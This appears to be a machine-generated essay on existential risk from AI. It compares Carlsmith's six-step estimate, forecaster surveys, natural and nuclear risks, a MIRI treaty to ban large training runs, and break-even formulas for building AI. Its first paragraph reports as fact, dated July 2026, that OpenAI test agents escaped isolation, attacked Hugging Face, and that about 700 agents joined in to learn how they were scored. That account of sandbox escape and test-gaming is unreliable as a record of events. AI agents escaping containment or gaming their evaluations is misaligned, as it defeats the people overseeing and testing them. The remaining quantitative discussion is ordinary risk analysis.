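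In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research found about 700 agents had joined in, mainly to work out how the test scored them. This is stronger evidence than a thought experiment, but it does not settle whether AI agents could survive an attempt to switch them off, which is different from breaking into a company's computers.

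### Breaking the catastrophe into steps

In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed six things that would all have to happen by 2070 for misaligned AI to cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power. He estimated the probability of each, given that the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
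|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, doing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
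| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate from 5% to more than 10%. Reviewers who gave their own probabilities for his argument reached estimates ranging from far below 0.001% to more than 75%. Even so, the method shows where people disagree. Someone who thinks 5% is too high can say whether they expect alignment to be easy or expect humans to stop the first dangerous systems in time.

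Multiplying steps is only safe if each probability really takes the earlier steps into account. Suppose there are six steps and each seems 60% likely. Then 0.6⁶ is about 5%. But suppose the 60% reflects doubt about what kind of world we live in. There is an even chance that we live in a world where AI is hard to control and each step has a 90% probability, or in one where it is easy to control and each step has a 30% probability. Taken alone, each step still has a 60% probability, but the chance of all six is very different:

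½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.3⁶ ≈ 27%

Almost all of this comes from the dangerous world. If the first step happens, it is evidence that we are in that world, so the probability of the second rises to 75%. If the second also happens, the probability of the third rises to 84%. Using 60% for every step ignores this evidence. Carlsmith asked for conditional probabilities, so his formula avoids the mistake, but it is hard to imagine that four alarming things have already happened and judge the fifth as if living in that world.

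Yudkowsky calls a related error the multiple-stage fallacy. Almost any outcome looks unlikely if someone splits it into enough stages and gives none of them a probability near 100%. Carlsmith's list also covers only one route to disaster, so it leaves out others, such as a dictator using obedient AI. The opposite bias can occur when someone lists the ways things could go well and multiplies the chances that each one fails. If the list leaves out a way to be safe, the estimated risk is too high.

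### Why the spread matters

Suppose two panels of ten experts both give an average risk of 5%. On the first, everyone says 5%. On the second, nine people say 0% and one says 50%. A government that had to make a single decision today might treat the panels alike. If it can wait or pay for research, it should treat them differently, because the second panel has a disagreement that research could settle. Evidence showing who is right would move the estimate to 0% or 50%, and the government would probably want a different policy in each case.

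The surveys look more like the second panel. In 2023, the middle half of answers to the general question spanned 19 percentage points, with a median of 5%. Quoting only the median hides the people who think the danger is severe. Their answers pull the mean up a lot, so the mean alone doesn't show that most researchers gave lower figures.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that governments should not base policy on probabilities of AI catastrophe. They consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but human extinction by AI has no such reference class. The second is to calculate from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with an asteroid's path, but nobody has a tested theory of how advanced AI will behave. The third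 is personal judgement, but forecasters can show that their judgement is good only through a track record, and they have none on events like this one.

A forecaster's record on other rare events would be of limited help in judging their estimate of the risk of AI extinction. If a hundred independent disasters each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 37% chance that none happens. In that case, a forecaster who said 0.01% for each would look slightly better than one who correctly said 1%, even though 0.01% is too low by a factor of a hundred. Many disagreements about the probability of AI extinction are this large.

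Some people who quote the numbers accept part of this criticism. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times, September 2026) quoted Hinton as saying that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

The usual reply is that governments have to decide anyway. A law that ignores the danger makes sense only if the danger is small or the law can't reduce it, so a government that leaves out the number is still making a judgement about the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that governments can choose policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible, such as better defences against cyberattacks. That works for measures with few downsides, but it doesn't help governments decide whether to halt AI development or ban open-weight models, which would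 sacrifice a lot for little safety if the risk is negligible and might be well worth it if the risk is 20%.

Defenders of the estimates can also say that the evidence is stronger than the argument suggests, because researchers can test some of Carlsmith's steps separately, for example by checking whether today's systems seek power in experiments, and forecasters build up a record on shorter-term questions about AI. But this evidence is not enough to distinguish a 2% risk from a 10% risk. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these studies give little support to a policy that makes sense at 10% but not at 2%.

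The problem is worse for net risk, which is the difference between two such numbers. If the risk is between 5% and 20% both with and without advanced AI, nobody can say whether AI makes humanity safer. Asking the same person about both worlds would help, because a bias such as an excessive fear of war would raise both numbers and partly cancel out when one is subtracted from the other.

### What underestimates of AI progress show

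Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave about a 2% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave about 9%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in the summer of 2025. AI researchers have also moved their estimates earlier. In 2022 they gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2060. A year later their date was 2047, and at the end of 2024 it was 2042.

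*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), however, cites limited data suggesting that forecasters in any period tend to place human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away. If so, many earlier forecasters were too optimistic about progress.

The recent errors matter for risk estimates that assume slow progress. The 2026 panel's median expert put the risk by 2100 five times higher under rapid progress than under slow, so a 2% estimate that depends on AI remaining an assistant for decades should be higher.

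But AI can arrive early without being harder to control, and the surveys suggest that researchers treat timing and risk as separate questions. Between 2022 and 2023, the date they predicted for machines surpassing people at every task moved 13 years earlier, while their median answer to the general extinction question stayed at 5% and the mean hardly changed. When the Forecasting Research Institute later checked the tournament's short-term questions, it found no relation between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The superforecasters' mistake about the Olympiad is therefore a reason to trust their low estimates less, but it doesn't show that the high estimates are right.

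### Has anyone asked about a world without advanced AI?

No study described here includes people's estimates of the same risk both with and without advanced AI. The 2022 tournament comes close, because its participants estimated both the risk from AI and the total risk from all causes. Subtracting the superforecasters' 2% for AI from their 9% for all causes gives roughly the risk from other causes in a world that probably has AI. That may differ from the risk in a world without AI, because AI may already have made a pandemic easier to start or stop.

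The 2026 panel allows a better comparison. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Under slow progress, the median estimates were 2% for the risk from AI and about 30% for AI's share of the total. Dividing 2% by 30% suggests a total risk of about 7%, though medians from different questions don't combine exactly. By this rough calculation, rapid progress adds about 8 percentage points of risk, and the risk from everything else is about 5% in both scenarios. If that is what the experts believe, they don't expect rapid AI progress to reduce the other risks much this century.

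This is still not the net risk of advanced AI. The slow scenario describes AI in 2030, and people in that world could still build advanced AI in 2045, so it resembles a delay more than a world without AI. The experts also said what they would expect if progress turned out to be slow, perhaps because of a war or an economic crisis, not what they would expect if somebody slowed it down. The question also leaves out catastrophes in which humanity loses control of its future but most people survive.

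The effect of who controls AI is even less clear. The panel's median expert gave about a 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. The experts in the Delphi study put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from the centralisation of power above 10%, even with precautions. Both results concern the danger of concentrated power, but neither group had to estimate how much wider control of advanced AI would reduce that danger or increase others. At least one questionnaire has asked people to rate concentrated and widely distributed AI on a scale from the highest potential benefit to the highest downside risk. Such ratings can show which arrangement people prefer, but they are not probabilities that can be compared with those for a world without AI.

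## How much danger would humanity face without advanced AI?

A numerical estimate of the risk in a world without advanced AI has to cover each danger separately. Natural disasters are the easiest to start with, because humanity has a very long record of surviving them.

### Natural disasters

Nobody can work out a rate of human extinction by counting past cases. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start instead from how long humans have lasted. If the yearly rate of extinction, μ, stays the same, the chance of surviving t years is:

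P(survival) = e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping us out each year, the chance of lasting this long would have been about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At a rate of 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been 10%, so the paper rules out that rate with less confidence. The upper limit on the rate is lower if the survival record includes the whole genus *Homo*.

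| Survival so far | Yearly extinction rate | Chance of surviving this long at that rate | Chance of extinction per century at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*) | 1 in 14,000 | One in a million | 0.7% |
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*) | 1 in 87,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 2 million years (genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 10% | 0.01% |

These are upper limits, and the real danger may be much smaller.

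One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation. Suppose it always takes 200,000 years to get from the first humans to the first scientists. Then every scientist will find that their species has survived for 200,000 years, even if almost every species like ours dies out sooner.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that a high extinction rate would also affect when the survivors become scientists. Suppose species typically last 1,000 years, and science depends on a chance development that takes a million years on average. The few species that develop science before dying out will mostly do so very early, after about 1,000 years. Their scientists would find a much shorter record of survival than ours. In this model, the bias never changes the 1 in 14,000 limit by more than a factor of about 1.2, or the 1 in 87,000 limit by more than a factor of 2.

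The reply doesn't work if science can't arise early, because then we can't learn anything from a long record. The paper calls such a rigid timetable implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before this behaviour became widespread in Europe, so the timing seems to depend a lot on chance.

Modern life may also have made old dangers worse. *Extinction of the human species*, a research review by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), cites the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that the limit does not account for the fragility of today's civilisation. For example, a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack, and air travel can spread a disease that would once have stayed in one region. But for a natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions would need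 to have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as the loosest of these limits allows, and about 870 times as dangerous as the strictest allows.

We can't use our long survival to estimate the risk from dangers our ancestors never faced. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If just 0.1% of nuclear wars would lead to human extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times the loosest upper limit on the yearly risk from all natural causes combined, and more than 250 times the strictest.

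### Nuclear war, pandemics and climate change

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from each major cause over the next hundred years. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he gave no new numbers, but said that the risk from climate change had gone down and the risk from nuclear war had gone up. For pandemics, he said some developments had raised the risk and others had lowered it.

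Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, compares Ord's figures with those of the superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament. As before, a catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity.

| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 4% | 0.074% |
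| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and similar | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | – | – |

Hadshar's comparison has no tournament forecasts for climate change. The pathogen figures come from a separate survey because the institute's funders worried that discussing pathogens in the tournament could spread dangerous information.

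**Nuclear war.** The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI, but their figures imply that only about one in fifty nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction. Many of the deaths would come from famine, because smoke from burning cities could rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight for years, causing crops to fail. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one team's estimate that over 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Even the higher estimate would leave about 3 billion people alive. Another team expects much less soot and a milder outcome.

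Ord kept his nuclear estimate low because scientists knew of no way that a war with current arsenals could kill everyone. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong's 2015 estimate was even lower, listed by the Forecasting Research Institute as 0.005%. But Ord's argument weakens if arsenals grow. The number of warheads had fallen from over 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,500, and in 2024 Ord thought it would probably rise again. Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in February 2026. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on reducing nuclear risk, had also withdrawn its support.

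**Pandemics.** ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible account of how a natural disease alone could kill everyone. Engineered pathogens are the greater worry, and the estimates of their risk are the furthest apart. Ord's estimate of 3.3% is more than 300 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction.

One critic of Ord estimates a much lower risk by multiplying five probabilities. The critic gives a 1% chance that a pathogen capable of wiping out humanity is biologically possible, a 10% chance that anyone could make it within a century, and a 20% chance that somebody makes and releases it. The critic then gives a 10% chance that public health measures fail in every major country and a 10% chance that vaccines and treatments come too late. Multiplied together, these give a risk of 2 in a million. The first probability is low because it is hard to kill everybody. The deadliest strain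 of Ebola kills about 90% of the people it infects, so even if it infected the whole world, hundreds of millions would survive.

This calculation understates the risk by treating the failures of quarantine and vaccines as independent. A disease that spreads for months without symptoms would make both more likely to fail. The result also depends heavily on the 1% probability that such a pathogen is possible. If that were 50%, the product would be 0.01%, the same as the superforecasters' estimate. In 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research on "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in all existing life, and warned that they might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Nobody has made one, but the warning makes it harder to be 99% sure that no such pathogen is possible. Ord did not publish a calculation behind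 his 3.3%, so critics can't tell which step he would dispute.

In his 2024 talk, Ord gave reasons to raise the estimate and reasons to lower it. During the Covid pandemic, researchers produced several vaccines within a year, though experts had expected it to take at least two. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample of wastewater could reveal a new disease before anyone falls ill, and better ventilation and ultraviolet light could slow its spread. But governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, and some scientists kept making pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Ord also expected language models to help more people learn how to make a biological weapon, unless developers removed that ability.

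**Climate change.** Emissions are now on a path well below the worst of the standard scenarios. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Ord points out that people lowered the risk by cutting emissions below what they would otherwise have been, whereas the narrower range showed that the risk had been lower than feared all along. Some extreme possibilities remain. In one very uncertain model, extremely high carbon dioxide levels break up a type of low cloud and add another 8°C. Most of the harm scientists expect is severe, but humanity would survive it.

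Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe at 1 in 6 from all causes and 1 in 10 from AI, which leaves about 7% for everything else. Half of that 7% comes from engineered pandemics, and most of the rest from other technologies, including ones that nobody has foreseen. Subtracting AI risk from the superforecasters' totals leaves about a 7% chance that a tenth of humanity dies, but only about a 0.6% chance of extinction. These remainders are rough, since the original estimates describe a world that may well have advanced AI.

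### How small hazards add up

If the yearly background hazard is h, the chance of at least one catastrophe in t years is:

P(catastrophe) = 1 − (1 − h)^t

| Yearly hazard | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.99% |

If the risk of a catastrophe is 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one in a thousand years is 63%. The yearly risks don't add up to 100% because some of the catastrophes would strike a world that had already had one. Extinction can happen only once, but humanity could go through several survivable catastrophes, and each might leave it less able to cope with the next.

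Ord's 7% risk per century is equivalent to about 0.07% a year, or roughly 52% over a thousand years. This assumes that the annual risk stays constant, which there is little reason to expect, and over long periods the trend matters more than the starting point. If the annual risk starts at 0.1% and doubles every century, the total risk reaches about 50% after 300 years. If it starts at the same level but halves every century, the total never exceeds about 18%.

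Uncertainty about the rate also affects the long-term risk. If the hazard is equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.19% a year, the average is still 0.1%, but the risk over a thousand years falls from 63% to about 47%, because humanity would probably get through the whole period at the lower rate.

There are good reasons to think the hazard could rise. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins consider it plausible that the greatest direct risk of extinction comes from technologies that don't exist yet. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis raises a similar worry, that some future invention may make civilisation easy to destroy. Biotechnology also keeps getting cheaper and easier to use, so a small group may eventually be able to do what once only a state could.

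The hazard could also fall. Astronomers have tracked most of the large asteroids that could threaten the Earth, and governments have scrapped most of their nuclear warheads. Ord hopes that humanity will reach "existential security", a state in which institutions keep the total risk permanently low. But the world's response to Covid disappointed him. Countries cooperated for a few months and then split along political lines, and health agencies he had admired performed poorly. To reach existential security without advanced AI, humanity would have to do better than this with the tools it has.

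### What keeping advanced AI unbuilt would take

Starting from today, a world without advanced AI would require a ban, and somebody would have to enforce it against companies and governments for as long as it lasted. A history where AI was never invented would need no such enforcement.

Yudkowsky and Soares call for a global ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its online supplement includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) develops a similar plan in more detail. Both groups work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Both plans are mainly meant to prevent superintelligence, but the 2025 agreement would also rule out advanced AI, because it would stop development before AI can automate AI research.

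The draft treaty's central rule limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and would have to accept monitoring. Training below 10²² would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so training another model on that scale would be illegal. People could keep using existing models, but the treaty would also forbid large amounts of further training on them.

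To check that everyone obeys, inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Countries would have 120 days to find their chips and move them there. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the work to see whether the operator had described it honestly. They would also track every new chip from the factory onwards.

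Controlling chips would not be enough, because better methods let developers do more with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, and nobody would have to report it. Eventually, home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. The plan therefore also bans research that makes leading AI systems more capable or cheaper to train. The treaty draft would let inspectors interview AI researchers and monitor where they work and live. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

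If a country broke the rules or refused to join, other countries would begin with sanctions, visa bans and similar pressure. The draft treaty allows them, as a last resort, to sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, signatories would not have to enforce the ban on outsiders themselves, but they would have to help with reasonable measures or at least not obstruct them.

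### Conflict, secret projects and surveillance

Enforcing the ban by force is the most immediate danger. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could start a nuclear war, which makes up much of the risk in a world without AI. The treaty draft describes such attacks as "escalatory" and requires them to be necessary, proportionate and limited to stopping the project, and it sets up a process for settling disputes first. These rules would help if the main powers agreed about the danger, but less so if a nuclear power decided that the ban was a plot to keep it weak. Sanctions might not stop that country, and an attack could do more harm than the project.

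Secret projects are another problem, although Scher and colleagues argue that large ones would be hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and because employees could report them. They admit that they can't predict how well the checks would work. World leaders might have to choose between letting a hidden project get ahead and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. Since the treaty leaves existing chips in place, a country that withdrew could start training very quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay training by a decade or more, but people would lose much of the safe use of AI that the treaty is supposed to preserve.

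The third worry is that a government could use the monitoring of chips and researchers against its citizens. Scher and colleagues accept this, and propose narrow powers, openness and international control as safeguards. Their main reply is that the alternative is worse, because without a ban they expect a private company to build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This is a serious argument against AI held by a few, but it is much weaker against widely distributed AI, because in that case the treaty might well concentrate power more than the technology would.

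The length of the ban makes all these problems harder. Scher and colleagues want it to last until researchers have had years of success in solving alignment problems and strong controls on misuse are in place, which could take decades. They think even a five-year ban might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to sign, and suggest starting with smaller steps that build trust. Some critics doubt that anything short of a world government could enforce such a ban.

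### What the three baselines imply

Ord's remaining 7% is a rough guide to the chance of an existential catastrophe in the first century of a world where nobody ever invented AI. The chance would probably be a little lower, because there would be no language models to help someone make a pathogen.

A halt at today's level has the same dangers, plus those of existing AI and of enforcing the ban. The halt may also be temporary. If a treaty had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about an even chance of lasting 35 years. Many plans for a permanent halt are therefore better understood as plans for a delay of unknown length, which might end suddenly and at a bad time.

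Based on Ord's figures, a planned thirty-year delay would carry about a 2% risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Based on the superforecasters' figures, the risk of extinction would be only about 0.2%. Neither estimate includes the burden of enforcing the delay or the later danger of introducing advanced AI.

Disagreement about the risk without AI explains only part of the dispute over AI. In the 2022 tournament, subtracting the median estimate for AI from the median for all causes leaves a catastrophe risk of about 8% among the experts and 7% among the superforecasters. Their estimates for AI itself differed by ten percentage points. For extinction, the same subtraction leaves about 3% among the experts and 0.6% among the superforecasters, a gap almost as large as the one between their estimates for AI. Subtracting medians gives only approximate results, but the comparison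 suggests that the two groups expect similar numbers of disasters without AI and disagree about whether humanity would survive them.

A high baseline risk favours building advanced AI only if AI would reduce the other dangers. If AI left them unchanged, they would add nearly the same risk with or without it. The baseline is therefore the most by which AI could reduce the total risk. On Ord's estimates, AI that removed every other danger this century would lower the risk by about 7 percentage points, less than the 10 points he attributes to AI itself. Over a thousand years, the maximum reduction is about 52 points if the risk per century stays constant, and far lower if humanity learns to control these dangers without AI.

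## When would building advanced AI lower the total risk?

Advanced AI would make humanity safer if it removed more danger than it brought. In a November 2023 Bloomberg column, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that it probably would. He said humanity needs better science to limit the risks it already faces from nuclear war, supervolcanoes and asteroids, and that strong AI is one way to get it. He accepted that AI might help terrorists make a bioweapon, but thought the internet had already made that a serious worry, and that AI might also help to find defences and cures. The column gives no evidence that the benefits are larger than the dangers, and Cowen conceded that nobody has a scientific way to measure whether AI raises or lowers the total risk.

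Few people seem to argue in public that building advanced AI would lower the total risk. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. It found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, 87 of them optimistic. Among the optimists, only five speakers argued that AI will solve humanity's other existential threats, in six chains of reasoning, while ten argued that nobody has a credible near-term path to superintelligence. The second argument is a reason to think AI isn't very dangerous, but not a reason to think humanity needs it for protection.

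One podcast isn't a fair sample of opinion, and an argument can be right even if few people make it. As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct it, the argument is that humanity faces grave threats and advanced AI would be able to neutralise them, so AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. That conclusion follows only if people use AI to neutralise the threats and others don't use it to make them worse.

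### How AI might reduce other dangers

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) states that safe and powerful AI could automate many of the measures that prevent other catastrophes. Four such uses come up often, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

**Pathogens.** AI could help people notice a new disease, work out how it spreads and design a vaccine. Nielsen (2025) points out in *ASI existential risk* that AlphaFold and similar systems have surpassed the best human scientists at work on proteins just by training on public data. A vaccine still needs trials, factories and people willing to take it, so faster design shortens only part of the delay. The same abilities also help attackers. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made an open-weight model far more helpful to someone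 trying to produce a pandemic agent. There is good evidence that AI can speed up biology, but it doesn't show whether defenders or attackers will gain more.

**Advice in crises.** During a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis, an AI adviser might spot a false alarm or think of a compromise that tired officials had missed. This is very hard to test, because nuclear crises are rare and nobody can rerun one without the advice. There is also a danger that the adviser ends up making the decisions when time is short. Nielsen mentions the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms helped wipe out more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes, and Dead Hand, a Soviet system designed to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if the country's leaders were dead.

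**Verifying agreements.** Countries often refuse to limit their weapons because they can't check that their rivals are doing the same, and they don't want foreign inspectors to see their secrets. An AI inspector might read a country's confidential records, report only whether the country had kept its promise, and then delete its copy of the records. This could make new treaties possible, including ones about AI. But both sides would have to trust a system that at least one of them didn't build, and a government that wanted to cheat could use AI to forge the records. So far, the case for this use rests on reasoning rather than experience.

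**AI could speed up safety research.** Developers already use AI for much of their own safety work, so this is its most practiced use. But safety research mainly reduces the danger from AI itself, so even perfect research could only eliminate the risk that AI adds.

### The break-even rule

How much transition risk is it worth accepting for a given reduction in the background hazard? As with natural extinction, the chance of getting through T years at a yearly hazard h is very close to e^(−hT). A world that builds advanced AI has to survive its introduction and then T years at the new hazard, h1, while a world without it has to survive T years at the old one, h0:

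P(survival with AI) = (1 − x) × e^(−h1T)

P(survival without AI) = e^(−h0T)

AI lowers the total risk if the first number is larger. Dividing both by e^(−h1T) and rearranging gives the limit on x:

x < 1 − e^(−(h0 − h1)T)

The table shows this limit for an h0 of 0.1% a year. It is illustrative arithmetic, since nobody knows the true hazards.

| Yearly hazard after AI (h1) | Limit on x over 100 years | Limit on x over 1,000 years |
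|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.05% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.09% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% or more | No risk is worth taking | No risk is worth taking |

As the last row shows, a high background hazard is no reason to build AI unless AI would lower it.

The answer also depends on the period considered. Suppose x is 10% and AI cuts the hazard from 0.1% to 0.05% a year. Over a century, the total risk is 14% with AI and 9.5% without it. Over a thousand years, it is 45% with AI and 63% without it. Building AI lowers the total risk only over periods longer than about 210 years, so people who care mainly about their grandchildren and people who care about the next thousand years could agree on all these numbers and still disagree about whether to build it.

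The limits over a thousand years depend on the hazard without AI staying high throughout. If that hazard halved every century, the total risk without AI would never exceed about 18%, so building AI with a transition risk above that could not lower the total risk, even if AI removed every other danger at once. The rule also covers only the chance of catastrophe, not any longer or richer lives that AI might bring.

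Who controls AI affects both x and h1. If many developers compete, they may skip safety tests, which raises x. If only a few have advanced AI, they may use their lead to seize power while everyone else is still catching up, and this raises x too. Afterwards, wide access gives more people the means to do harm each year, but also gives more people the means to prevent it. These invented figures show how such effects could combine:

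| Who has advanced AI | x | Yearly hazard afterwards | Total risk over 100 years | Total risk over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Many people, and defences keep up | 2% | 0.05% | 6.8% | 41% |
| Many people, and defences fall behind | 2% | 0.15% | 15.7% | 78% |
| A few people | 6% | 0.02% | 7.9% | 23% |

With these numbers, widely held AI is either the safest or the most dangerous arrangement over a century, depending on h1. Over a thousand years, control by a few is the safest, because its lower yearly hazard eventually outweighs its more dangerous start. Other invented figures would give different rankings. Anyone arguing for or against wide distribution therefore has to address the dangers of both the transition and the world that follows.

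### How long to wait

The break-even rule compares building AI now with never building it. If researchers are making AI safer, there is also the option of building it later. Suppose the transition risk x shrinks by a proportion k each year while people wait, and the background hazard stays at h0. Suppose also that once AI arrives safely, it ends all other risk. If people wait t years, the chance that humanity comes through is:

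P(survival) = e^(−h0t) × (1 − x)

Waiting one more year lowers x by about kx. It also exposes humanity to the hazard h0, which costs about h0(1 − x), because a catastrophe during the wait only matters in futures where AI would have gone well. Waiting is worthwhile until the gain falls to the level of the cost:

kx = h0(1 − x), so x = h0 / (k + h0)

If k is 10% and h0 is 0.1%, the threshold is about 1%. At a transition risk of 5%, waiting another year would remove about half a percentage point of risk and add less than a tenth of a point. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is about thirty years, which lowers the total risk from 20% to about 4%, including the danger during the wait.

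The weakest assumption is that success ends all other risk. If some hazard remains after AI arrives, waiting costs less, because AI wouldn't have given complete protection anyway. For any fixed span of years long enough to include the wait, the rule becomes:

x = (h0 − h1) / (k + h0 − h1)

With h1 at 0.05%, the threshold falls to about 0.5%, and reaching it takes about seven more years. If h1 is as high as h0, building advanced AI would not lower the total risk at any date.

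The threshold also depends on how fast safety research is progressing. If k is only 1% a year, the threshold rises to about 9%, since there is less to gain by waiting. If research has stopped, the original rule favours building AI at once as long as it has any chance of going well. This strange result comes from assuming a constant hazard, which would eventually destroy humanity if AI never arrived.

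A government might accept more risk than is good for humanity. If it thinks it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed by an enemy, it would accept a transition risk of up to about 9%, even though humanity's threshold is 1%. If a newly published safety technique then cuts the transition risk from 12% to 5%, a government that had been waiting goes ahead, and humanity faces a 5% risk that waiting longer could have reduced to 1%. Better safety research can therefore make a disaster more likely if it leads someone to go ahead too soon.

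*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) also favours delay, but from different assumptions. It guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. On the estimates in Ord's *The Precipice*, a year's delay adds only about 0.001 percentage points of risk from nuclear war, and a tenth of that from all natural disasters together. The total added risk from every danger other than AI is still only about 0.07 points.

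The straight-line assumption is doubtful, because getting from 2% to 1% is probably much harder than getting from 50% to 49%. Near the end, waiting might therefore add more risk than it removes. The 2022 report also treats it as true by definition that an aligned superintelligence would end all further existential risk, because it would be harmless and powerful enough to do so. But a system able to prevent a war might not be given the authority to do it, and governments might go to war to stop a rival from having such a system.

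A better argument for hurrying is that other dangerous technologies are on the way. If superintelligence came first, it might protect humanity when engineered pathogens became easy to make. If it came last, humanity would have to survive the other technologies without its help and then face the risk from AI as well. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that hurrying would leave less time for alignment, which could cancel the benefit. It favors slowing down the dangerous technologies and speeding up the protective ones, so that AI can be delayed without the other risks building up.

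### Can faster growth shorten a dangerous period?

So far, the hazard without AI has stayed constant or fallen on its own. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, let it depend on how advanced technology is. Each level of technology has its own yearly hazard, and a growing civilisation passes through every level once. The total hazard is then:

total hazard = the sum, over all levels, of (yearly hazard at that level × years spent there)

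Faster growth means fewer years at each stage of development. Suppose one stage carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year. If it lasts sixty years, the total risk is about 26%. Doubling the speed of growth shortens the stage to thirty years and lowers the total to about 14%. If humanity stayed at that stage forever, a catastrophe would eventually be certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that sets the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might have been lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

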